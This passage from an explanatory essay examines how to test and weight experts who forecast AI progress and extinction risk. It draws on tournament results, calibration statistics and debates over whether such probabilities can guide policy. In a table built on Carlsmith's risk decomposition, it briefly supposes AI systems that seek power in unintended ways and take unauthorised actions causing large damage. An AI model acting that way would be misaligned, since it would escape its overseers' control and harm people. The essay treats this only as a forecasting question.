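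Averaging the panel's forecasts doesn't remove a shared error either. Murphy and colleagues note that the "wisdom of the crowd" usually assumes independent and unbiased judgments. If every expert's forecast contains the same error b as well as an individual error of typical size σ, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose all experts share a bias that makes their forecasts 20 points too low, and each also has an individual error of typically 15 points. A single expert will then typically miss by 25 points, the average of ten experts by 20.6 and the average of 339 experts by 20.0.

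A good record on other subjects doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Overall, the forecasts matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The commissioner should therefore ask for each panelist's error as well as her rank, and compare both with a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. If nobody on the panel beats the rule, the commissioner has little reason to pay for the panel. But the rule can be wrong in the same direction as the panel. If Cotra had followed the long-run trend, she would have forecast less than 20 hours, even lower than the 24 she chose. So before any results come in, the commissioner should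 also ask each panelist which single development would make most of her forecasts wrong in the same direction, and how likely she thinks it is. In early 2025, a good answer would have been that the recent acceleration in AI progress might continue.

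## Whether short-run accuracy says who is right about long-run risk

Before a commissioner gives extra weight to the extinction forecasts of panelists with the best records on AI benchmarks, she needs to know whether people who are right about next year also tend to be right about 2100. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. Some questions would be settled within two or three years, and others concerned the end of the century. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and half were experts in fields such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

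### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
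| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four questions. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

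Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily explain. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

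### No link with forecasts of extinction

Rose Hadshar and the institute published both groups' median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe meant more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
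| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid them to persuade others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

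After the 38 questions resolved, the institute checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A commissioner who listened only to the most accurate participants would have had no clear reason to become more or less worried.

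### What could explain the missing link

The tournament may have been too small to detect a weak link. With 169 people, the 95% margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 1.96/√168, or 0.15. By the formula in the section on self-ratings, a correlation of 0.15 would mean the more accurate of two random participants would also be the more worried about 55% of the time. The result does rule out a strong link between scores and worry, in either direction.

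The result is weaker evidence about skill than about scores, because luck also affects scores on 38 questions, especially when several depend on the same pace of AI progress. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as a correlation of only 0.15 between scores and worry (0.3 × √0.25). *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers could have experiences, also found forecasting accuracy largely unrelated to people's long-run views, but it measured accuracy with only two questions, both about what other participants would answer.

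The organisers had also recruited people who were already good at forecasting or knew a lot, and correlations shrink when everyone is similar. If skill and worry have a correlation of r among people in general, and skill varies only u times as much within the tournament, the correlation there is about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.4 and u = 0.5, it falls to 0.21. Forecasting skill could therefore help tell informed views of AI risk from uninformed ones, but it could be much less useful for choosing between two good forecasters.

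Alternatively, skill at short-run questions may not transfer to long-run ones. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that usually resolved within a year or two, and nobody has tested them on forecasts for 2100. If the skill doesn't transfer, that is a reason to distrust everyone's long-run forecasts, including those of the AI experts, who have no long-run record either.

The short-run questions may also have had little to do with what the two sides disagree about. According to the institute's announcement, as quoted by a reader, the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people make the same forecast, the outcome can't favour either of them. Participants' scores also covered climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so good forecasts on AI could cancel out bad ones elsewhere.

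A survey after the tournament suggests that the pace of AI explains only part of the disagreement. Hadshar reports how participants' estimates changed when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can cheaply replace all human labour.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
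| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The assumption reduced the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. A superforecaster who learned from the olympiad result that AI was progressing much faster than he had thought could raise his estimate fourfold and still be far below the experts. This seems the most convincing explanation of why the link is missing for AI, because it applies however many benchmark questions the organisers ask.

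The participants may also sincerely disagree about the distant future even if they were accurate about the near future. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried ones put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from their general views of the world, such as how quickly large changes usually happen.

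Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong. This would explain why the XPT participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. But someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

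The institute also found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because many of them know one another.

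### Why nobody can calibrate a 3% risk of extinction

Organisers can't simply collect more forecasts of extinction until they know who is right. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk of 3% at the usual 5% level, they need

0.97ⁿ < 0.05,

which takes 99 trials without the event. To rule out the superforecasters' 0.38%, they would need 787. A car insurer can observe that many drivers in a day, but humanity gets only one trial, and survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' median over the AI experts' by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962/0.97).

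Organisers could instead score panelists on other rare events, such as large power cuts or dam failures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard it would be to catch someone who exaggerates small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better average logarithmic score, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

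These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough with either score. If the organisers asked only about such rare events, one or two thousand questions would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration undetectable, but a ministry with a panel of ten still couldn't detect it. And someone who is well calibrated about dam failures could be badly wrong about AI.

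### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who are computer scientists, conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways:

- *From past cases.* An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Nothing in the past closely resembles human extinction by AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution don't show whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI.
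- *From a theory.* Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know enough physics to estimate how often a huge one happens. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop.
- *From personal judgment.* The forecaster can ask people to trust her record, but her record doesn't cover events like this one.

They point out that even among the XPT's AI experts, a quarter put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They think a government needs better reasons than these estimates to restrict what people may do, such as by stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can download.

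They also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. But they leave out reasons why estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions, which is a position about policy. A commissioner who wants to know which experts are competent has to consider errors in both directions.

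One of their arguments about inflated estimates is weak. They say that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the upper end of their range. Suppose a panelist thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. A strictly proper score rewards her for reporting the mean, about 3.4%, although her middle value is only 0.1%. But the mean is her overall probability of extinction, so it is the right number for deciding what to do, and the scoring rule hasn't made her exaggerate.

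Some defenders of such probabilities reply that governments can't avoid using them. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* notes that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so anyone choosing between policies needs at least a rough idea of how large it is. Suppose a safeguard costs €5 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that the ministry counts as a loss of €1 trillion. The safeguard is worth its price if the probability of catastrophe is above

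5 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 1%.

A ministry that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%. The two groups' XPT medians for catastrophe by 2100 are 2.13% and 12%, so both groups would support the safeguard. Their disagreement would matter if the safeguard cost €25 billion, because the threshold would then be 5% and the ministry would have to decide which group to believe.

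Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, similarly points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Hickman, who worked on the XPT before joining the forecasting site Metaculus, says it is better to state such beliefs as numbers that others can question.

This reply shows that a ministry needs a probability, but not that any particular expert's probability is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and propose policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. This approach works for cheap safeguards, but a ministry still has to decide whether to adopt expensive ones. If it decides to do nothing, it should have to justify the low probability this implies.

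### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the example of two coins, one known to be fair and one biased towards an unknown side. The chance of heads is 50% for both, although you know much more about the first coin. According to the post, this is not a problem, because anyone who cares how much an expert knows can ask.

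Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that governments ask regularly. As a hypothetical example, a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side out of six certainly has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
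- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two sides certainly have no star, so the Plausibility is 4/6.
- A reasonable probability is 1/3, if the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). So two experts can have the same Belief but very different probabilities.

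| Expert | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

These experts agree about the evidence for catastrophe, so a commissioner should ask the sceptic what evidence she has against it and why the worried expert doesn't accept that evidence. Without the extra numbers, the commissioner might have spent the day on arguments that both experts accept.

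The mathematics is less helpful. When an expert has very slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as C = 0.1% and N = 0, the formula gives a probability of 100%. Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn shows that if two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the combined result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and contradictions between the experts.

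| Treatment of the remainder | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| It is all ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| It is all evidence against; drop contradictions and rescale (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| It is all evidence against; count contradictions as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |

Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, and says the main purpose is to understand and communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. Another drawback for a commissioner looking for incompetence is that she can't score a statement that something is 32% plausible against what happens as simply as she can score a probability.

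She can still ask Lohn's two questions as well as the usual one: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Panelists who claim to have no ignorance about AI in 2100 deserve scepticism, whether their risk estimate is 0.1% or 30%.

### Skill with technology and skill with politics

Even a good record on AI may cover only part of the subject. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best AI forecasters succeeded by taking steady trends in computing and performance seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to matter more from now on, and there are no such trends for predicting how the US Congress or the Chinese government will react to AI.

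Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents. He also roughly predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected far more AI propaganda than there was, and he wrongly expected the internet to divide into separate ideological zones. Nardo sees a similar weakness in *AI 2027*, which predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete.

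Two scenarios, both partly by the same person, are a small sample, and Nardo chose the examples after seeing what happened. Still, the argument fits Kahneman and Klein's findings on fractionated expertise, and it matters for extinction estimates because these depend on whether governments intervene. Superforecasters have the opposite gap. They earned their records mostly on politics and economics, and they did worse than AI experts on the XPT's AI questions. A commissioner could ask AI specialists what models will be able to do and superforecasters how governments will respond, and test both groups on recent questions of the same kind.

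### Testing the steps that resolve soon

To use such specialised skills, she has to break the long-run claim into steps. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who did this for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The questions on the right are examples that organisers could ask today.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Related question that could resolve within two years |
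|---|---|---|
| Companies can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | Will an AI agent run a small online shop at a profit for three months in a set trial? |
| They have strong incentives to use it | 80% | How many of the 20 largest banks will let AI agents make payments without human approval? |
| Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that seeks power in unintended ways but looks attractive to use | 40% | Will a named training method cut unauthorised actions by 90% in tests its designers haven't seen? |
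| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Will a regulator find that an AI agent's unauthorised actions cost over $100 million? |

Multiplying the steps gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%. Suppose a sceptic accepts the other numbers but replaces the 40% with 2%. Her total is 0.7%, a twentieth of Carlsmith's. They disagree only about how hard it is to make AI safe, so the organisers should write most of their questions about that. More questions about capabilities would not help settle the disagreement.

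Small errors compound when people multiply estimates for several steps. If a panelist's estimate for each of the four steps is a quarter too high, the product is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times the correct value. If each is a quarter too low, the product is less than a third of the correct value. Scoring panelists on related short-run questions can reveal a tendency to estimate too high or too low, but the organisers still have to assume that it carries over to the four steps.

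They can also ask each panelist how a near-term event would change her mind. If E is the event and X is extinction, her answers should satisfy

P(X) = P(E) × P(X if E happens) + P(not E) × P(X if E doesn't happen).

Hickman illustrates the idea with someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the current estimate, which is ten times the whole estimate. Either the current estimate is too low, or the attack shouldn't change it so much. Hickman's worried character starts at 10%, gives the attack an 80% chance, and would move to 10.2% if it happened. His numbers are consistent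 if he would fall to 9.2% without an attack. The organisers can find such inconsistencies immediately, and score the forecasts of the attack later.

Both sides of the dispute over probabilities see value in forecasts of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects if the outcomes are clear and matter in practice. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to learn whether machine-learning researchers, superforecasters or prediction markets forecast them best. They also say that nobody yet knows how to extend such track records to long-run questions.

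The XPT's next results may help, because more of its questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). The institute also plans to check whether participants who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the rest in their views about extinction.

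## Setting a pass mark and acting on failures

Once a commissioner has scored her panel on seed questions, she has to decide how low a score is too low and what to do about the people below it. Suppose every panelist gives 90% ranges on ten questions and fails if six or fewer of the ranges contain the truth. The chance that a calibrated expert gets exactly k hits is

C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. Adding this up for k from 0 to 6 gives her a 1.3% chance of failing. For an overconfident expert whose ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the same sum with 0.6 and 0.4 gives 62%.

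| Test | Calibrated expert fails | Overconfident expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 6 hits or fewer | 1.3% | 62% |
| 10 questions, 7 hits or fewer | 7.0% | 83% |
| 20 questions, 14 hits or fewer | 1.1% | 87% |

What a result means also depends on how common overconfidence is. If 300 of 1,000 experts are overconfident in this way and the other 700 are calibrated, then on ten questions with the six-hit limit, 185 of the 300 fail, and so do 9 of the 700. About 95% of those who fail (185 of 194) are overconfident, but so are 14% of those who pass (115 of 806). With twenty questions, 97% of those who fail and 5% of those who pass are overconfident.

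A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure, and it is very weak evidence when most of the panel is overconfident. If 70% of the experts were overconfident, which is plausible given the scores on Cooke's panels, nearly half of those who passed the ten-question test would be overconfident.

These figures assume independent questions, but questions about AI tend to depend on the same few developments. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a surprise that lowers everyone's hit rate by 50 percentage points. The calibrated expert then hits 95% of the time in ordinary years and 45% in a surprising one, which still averages 90%. The overconfident expert's rates are 65% and 15%. On the ten-question test, the calibrated expert now fails 9% of the time and the overconfident one 54%. Only 72% of those who fail are overconfident, and so are 18% of those who pass. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood describe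 the same problem with forecasts of US presidential elections, where state results are so correlated within a year that it would take decades to millennia to find out whether the forecasts are any good. If most of a panel fails at once, the commissioner should check whether one event explains the misses before blaming the panelists.

The best limit depends on what happens to people who fail. If they only have to answer more questions, she can be strict. Suppose anyone with seven hits or fewer gets ten new questions, and only a second score of seven or fewer counts as failing. A calibrated expert then fails 0.5% of the time and an overconfident one 69%. Both rates are better than those of the single test with the six-hit limit, and about 70% of the panel would not need the second test. She should fix the limit before she sees any scores. Otherwise she could, perhaps without meaning to, pick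 the one that removes the people whose extinction estimates she finds embarrassing.

### Feedback and a second test

The mildest response to a failure is to show the panelist how she did and test her again. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of people's confidence about blackjack strategy, used a very short version of this. An experimenter showed each participant a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence and spent about a minute explaining it and suggesting improvements. In earlier studies, similar feedback had reduced overconfidence by making people less confident.

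People can become less confident without learning which of their answers to doubt. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 trainee doctors diagnosed 12 cases, and about half of them received feedback. The feedback didn't improve their calibration. Doctors who received it were less confident than the others on the cases they got right (5.9 against 6.5 on the study's scale), but about as confident on the cases they got wrong (5.1 against 5.3). Their confidence was therefore 0.8 points higher on right diagnoses than on wrong ones, compared with 1.2 points for the doctors without feedback. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is uncertain whether the feedback did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

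*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* reports a better result from an experiment with 61 people, who did a visual task and rated their confidence while the researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep performance steady. The trained group's confidence ratings came to match their accuracy better, while the comparison group's got worse. The researchers call the gains "domain-general", meaning that they carried over to another kind of task. A commissioner would hope for this, but experts can't practise judging AI catastrophes the way people can practise judging images, by making a long series of judgments and learning almost at once whether each was right.

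The gains may also fade. *The effects of procedural and conceptual knowledge on visual learning* taught people a subject instead of training their calibration. They were overconfident about new tasks before the lessons, showed no significant overconfidence right after them, and were overconfident again at a delayed test. The forecasters in the intelligence tournament who had about an hour of training stayed well calibrated for longer, but they also worked in teams and kept seeing the results of their forecasts.

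A second test should come at least a few weeks after the feedback and cover a different part of the subject. Even then, an expert who has learned nothing may pass by luck. Under the six-hit limit, overconfident experts who fail average five hits on that test. If they learn nothing, they will average six on the next one, and 38% of them will pass. A pass after a failure is encouraging, but the commissioner should also look at the width of the panelist's ranges and ask her what she now does differently.

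### Correcting the numbers

Organisers can adjust an expert's answers instead of changing the expert. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth 60% of the time need to be about twice as wide to contain it 90% of the time (1.645/0.842 ≈ 1.95). But six hits out of ten are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the right widening factor could be anything from 1.06 to about 5. Ten questions are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to show how large a correction one person needs.

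Organisers can estimate the bias of a whole group more precisely, as Bright Line Watch does. This group of political scientists monitors American democracy and regularly asks other experts how likely various threats to it are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared 69 past forecasts of bad events with what happened. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, but 22% occurred. He then fitted a smooth curve relating the experts' probabilities to how often such events happened. The curve lowers a median forecast of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, but barely changes very high ones.

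| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 |

Someone who said 22% every time would also have scored 0.17, so the uncorrected median was no better than knowing the base rate. Yet the experts had sorted the events well. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only one happened, while 13 of the 16 above 75% did. Expert C in the section on scoring had the same problem, and could tell likely events from unlikely ones but gave them the wrong probabilities. A correction can fix that, but it can't help someone like Expert D, whose probabilities had almost no relation to what happened.

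Little appears to have fitted and scored the curve on the same events, so the improvement will probably be smaller on new ones. The pessimistic bias was also smaller among specialists in American politics than among other political scientists, and largest among people who gave US democracy the lowest ratings, so a single correction is too strong for some experts and too weak for others.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to a July 2026 survey of 568 experts. After correction, the experts gave a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that year, close to the 17% on the forecasting site Metaculus. But Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement in 2027 or 2028 not to enforce a court order, while the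 corrected expert forecast and the forecasts from three AI systems were all between 11% and 24%. If American politics has changed since the years that supplied the data for the correction, the corrected forecasts could be too low, but nobody can check this until the events resolve.

Bright Line Watch also left some forecasts uncorrected. The experts thought that if a losing candidate refused to concede, there was a 27% chance that the loser or nobody would be sworn in. The political scientists who run the survey suspect this is too high, but they had no earlier forecasts of this type from which to calculate a correction.

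A ministry is in the same position with forecasts of extinction. The fact that political scientists turned out to be too gloomy does not justify halving the estimates of worried AI experts. Little mentions, in support of his finding, that experts on existential risk were more pessimistic than superforecasters, but this shows only that the two groups disagree. The XPT has not yet shown which group is closer to the truth. Most panels on AI capabilities expected slower progress than occurred, which would suggest raising the estimates instead, but that record is not evidence about how well experts forecast harm.

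Standard formulas can also behave strangely at the extremes. A common one, logistic recalibration, is

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds),

where a shifts all the forecasts up or down and b makes them more or less extreme. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it improved the Brier scores of AI forecasting systems by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. For an overconfident panelist, organisers might find that a = 0 and b = 0.5 fit best, which turns 95% into 81% and 5% into 19%. If they apply the same formula to the chance of extinction, a sceptic's 0.1% becomes 3.1% and a worried panelist's 30% becomes 40%. Both go up, because the formula pulls everything towards 50%, and 50% is not a neutral answer to the question of whether AI will kill everyone. Corrections should stay within the range of probabilities, and the kinds of question, from which the organisers calculated them.

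### Lowering the weight or leaving someone out

Giving a panelist less weight avoids having to calculate what her answer should have been. Cooke's classical model gives many experts no weight at all, but Hanea and Nane insist that "weight zero does not mean value zero". Experts with no weight are worth keeping on the panel mainly because they can still contribute facts and objections to the discussion. Removing them can also change the combined answer, because the lowest and highest answers on the panel set the background range for everyone. In a study of melting ice sheets, removing one expert with no weight reduced the statistical accuracy of the combined answer from 0.7 to 0.3, though by Hanea and Nane's own standard both scores are good and the difference means little.

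Excluding a panelist completely makes sense if she fails again on new questions after feedback, her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right, and her explanations show no special knowledge. It also makes sense if she keeps defending contradictions after the organisers have pointed them out, but one bad score on ten questions isn't enough to justify it.

### What testing costs

Some experts will refuse to take a test, and the well-known ones have the most to lose. Organisers can make it easier to agree by keeping individual scores private. Bright Line Watch, for example, has an outside company manage its invitations so that the experts remain anonymous. If people still refuse, the commissioner can report their estimates separately as untested. She shouldn't assume that they would have done as well as those who agreed. In Little's data, experts who had completed only one or two surveys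 made the worst forecasts, and those who had completed ten or more did better.

Panelists may learn to pass the test without becoming better judges, for example by giving very wide ranges if the organisers score only whether each range contains the right answer. Organisers also need new questions for every round, which is difficult in a field with so few good ones.

A test can also favour the people who wrote it. When Bright Line Watch and Metaculus announced a tournament on threats to US democracy, a reader of *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) complained that left-wing academics had drawn up the list and left out anything that might make the current administration look better. The complaint doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) found no signs of bias in the experts' ratings of democracy.

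But a one-sided list makes the results harder to interpret. Of the 82 events in Little's collection, 73 were clearly bad for democracy, so he couldn't check whether the experts also overestimated the chance of good or neutral ones. They may be pessimists, or they may exaggerate the chance of unusual events of any kind, which is a common tendency according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022). If an AI panel answers only questions about accidents and misbehaviour, organisers won't be able to tell which explanation fits its worried members. They should include about as many questions where "yes" would be good news, such as whether a new safeguard will pass an independent test.

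Question writers can also make everyone look overconfident by choosing tricky questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* reports that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers draw questions at random from a natural set instead of picking them. So organisers could list every safety experiment due in the next six months and pick twenty at random. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate the questions and stake their reputations on the answers. This takes longer than hiring one person to write the questions, but it makes it harder for either side to claim that the test was rigged.

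### Keeping the argument without the number

Failure is most painful when nobody can replace the specialist who failed. Suppose only one panelist has studied how thieves could steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Her ranges contained the truth five times out of ten on the first test and four out of ten on the second. She now says there is a 95% chance of a major theft within two years.

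The commissioner can ask her for a written explanation without probabilities. It should describe how a theft would work, which defences would stop it, the evidence for each step and what would change her mind. She should leave out phrases such as "almost certainly", because they would convey her overconfidence. Three or four panelists with good calibration scores then estimate the chance of a theft, read her explanation, question her about it and estimate again. She can correct their factual errors, but she doesn't see their numbers, so she can't argue them towards 95%. If their median rises from 10% to 30%, her knowledge has affected the panel's answer even though her own probability has no weight.

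If the expert's earlier forecasts gave higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, the commissioner can also use her rankings. She may be a good judge of which of five defences would fail first, even if she can't say how likely any of them is to fail. Her 95% estimate belongs in an appendix next to her test results, so readers can see what the panel set aside. The same procedure applies if her estimate is 0.01%.

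This works only if the other panelists understand her. Before making a second estimate, each of them should explain her argument back to her, and a security expert from a neighbouring field should check her main factual claims. If the others can't explain it to her satisfaction, their estimates don't reflect what she knows, and the commissioner should report that the panel has no reliable estimate for that step.
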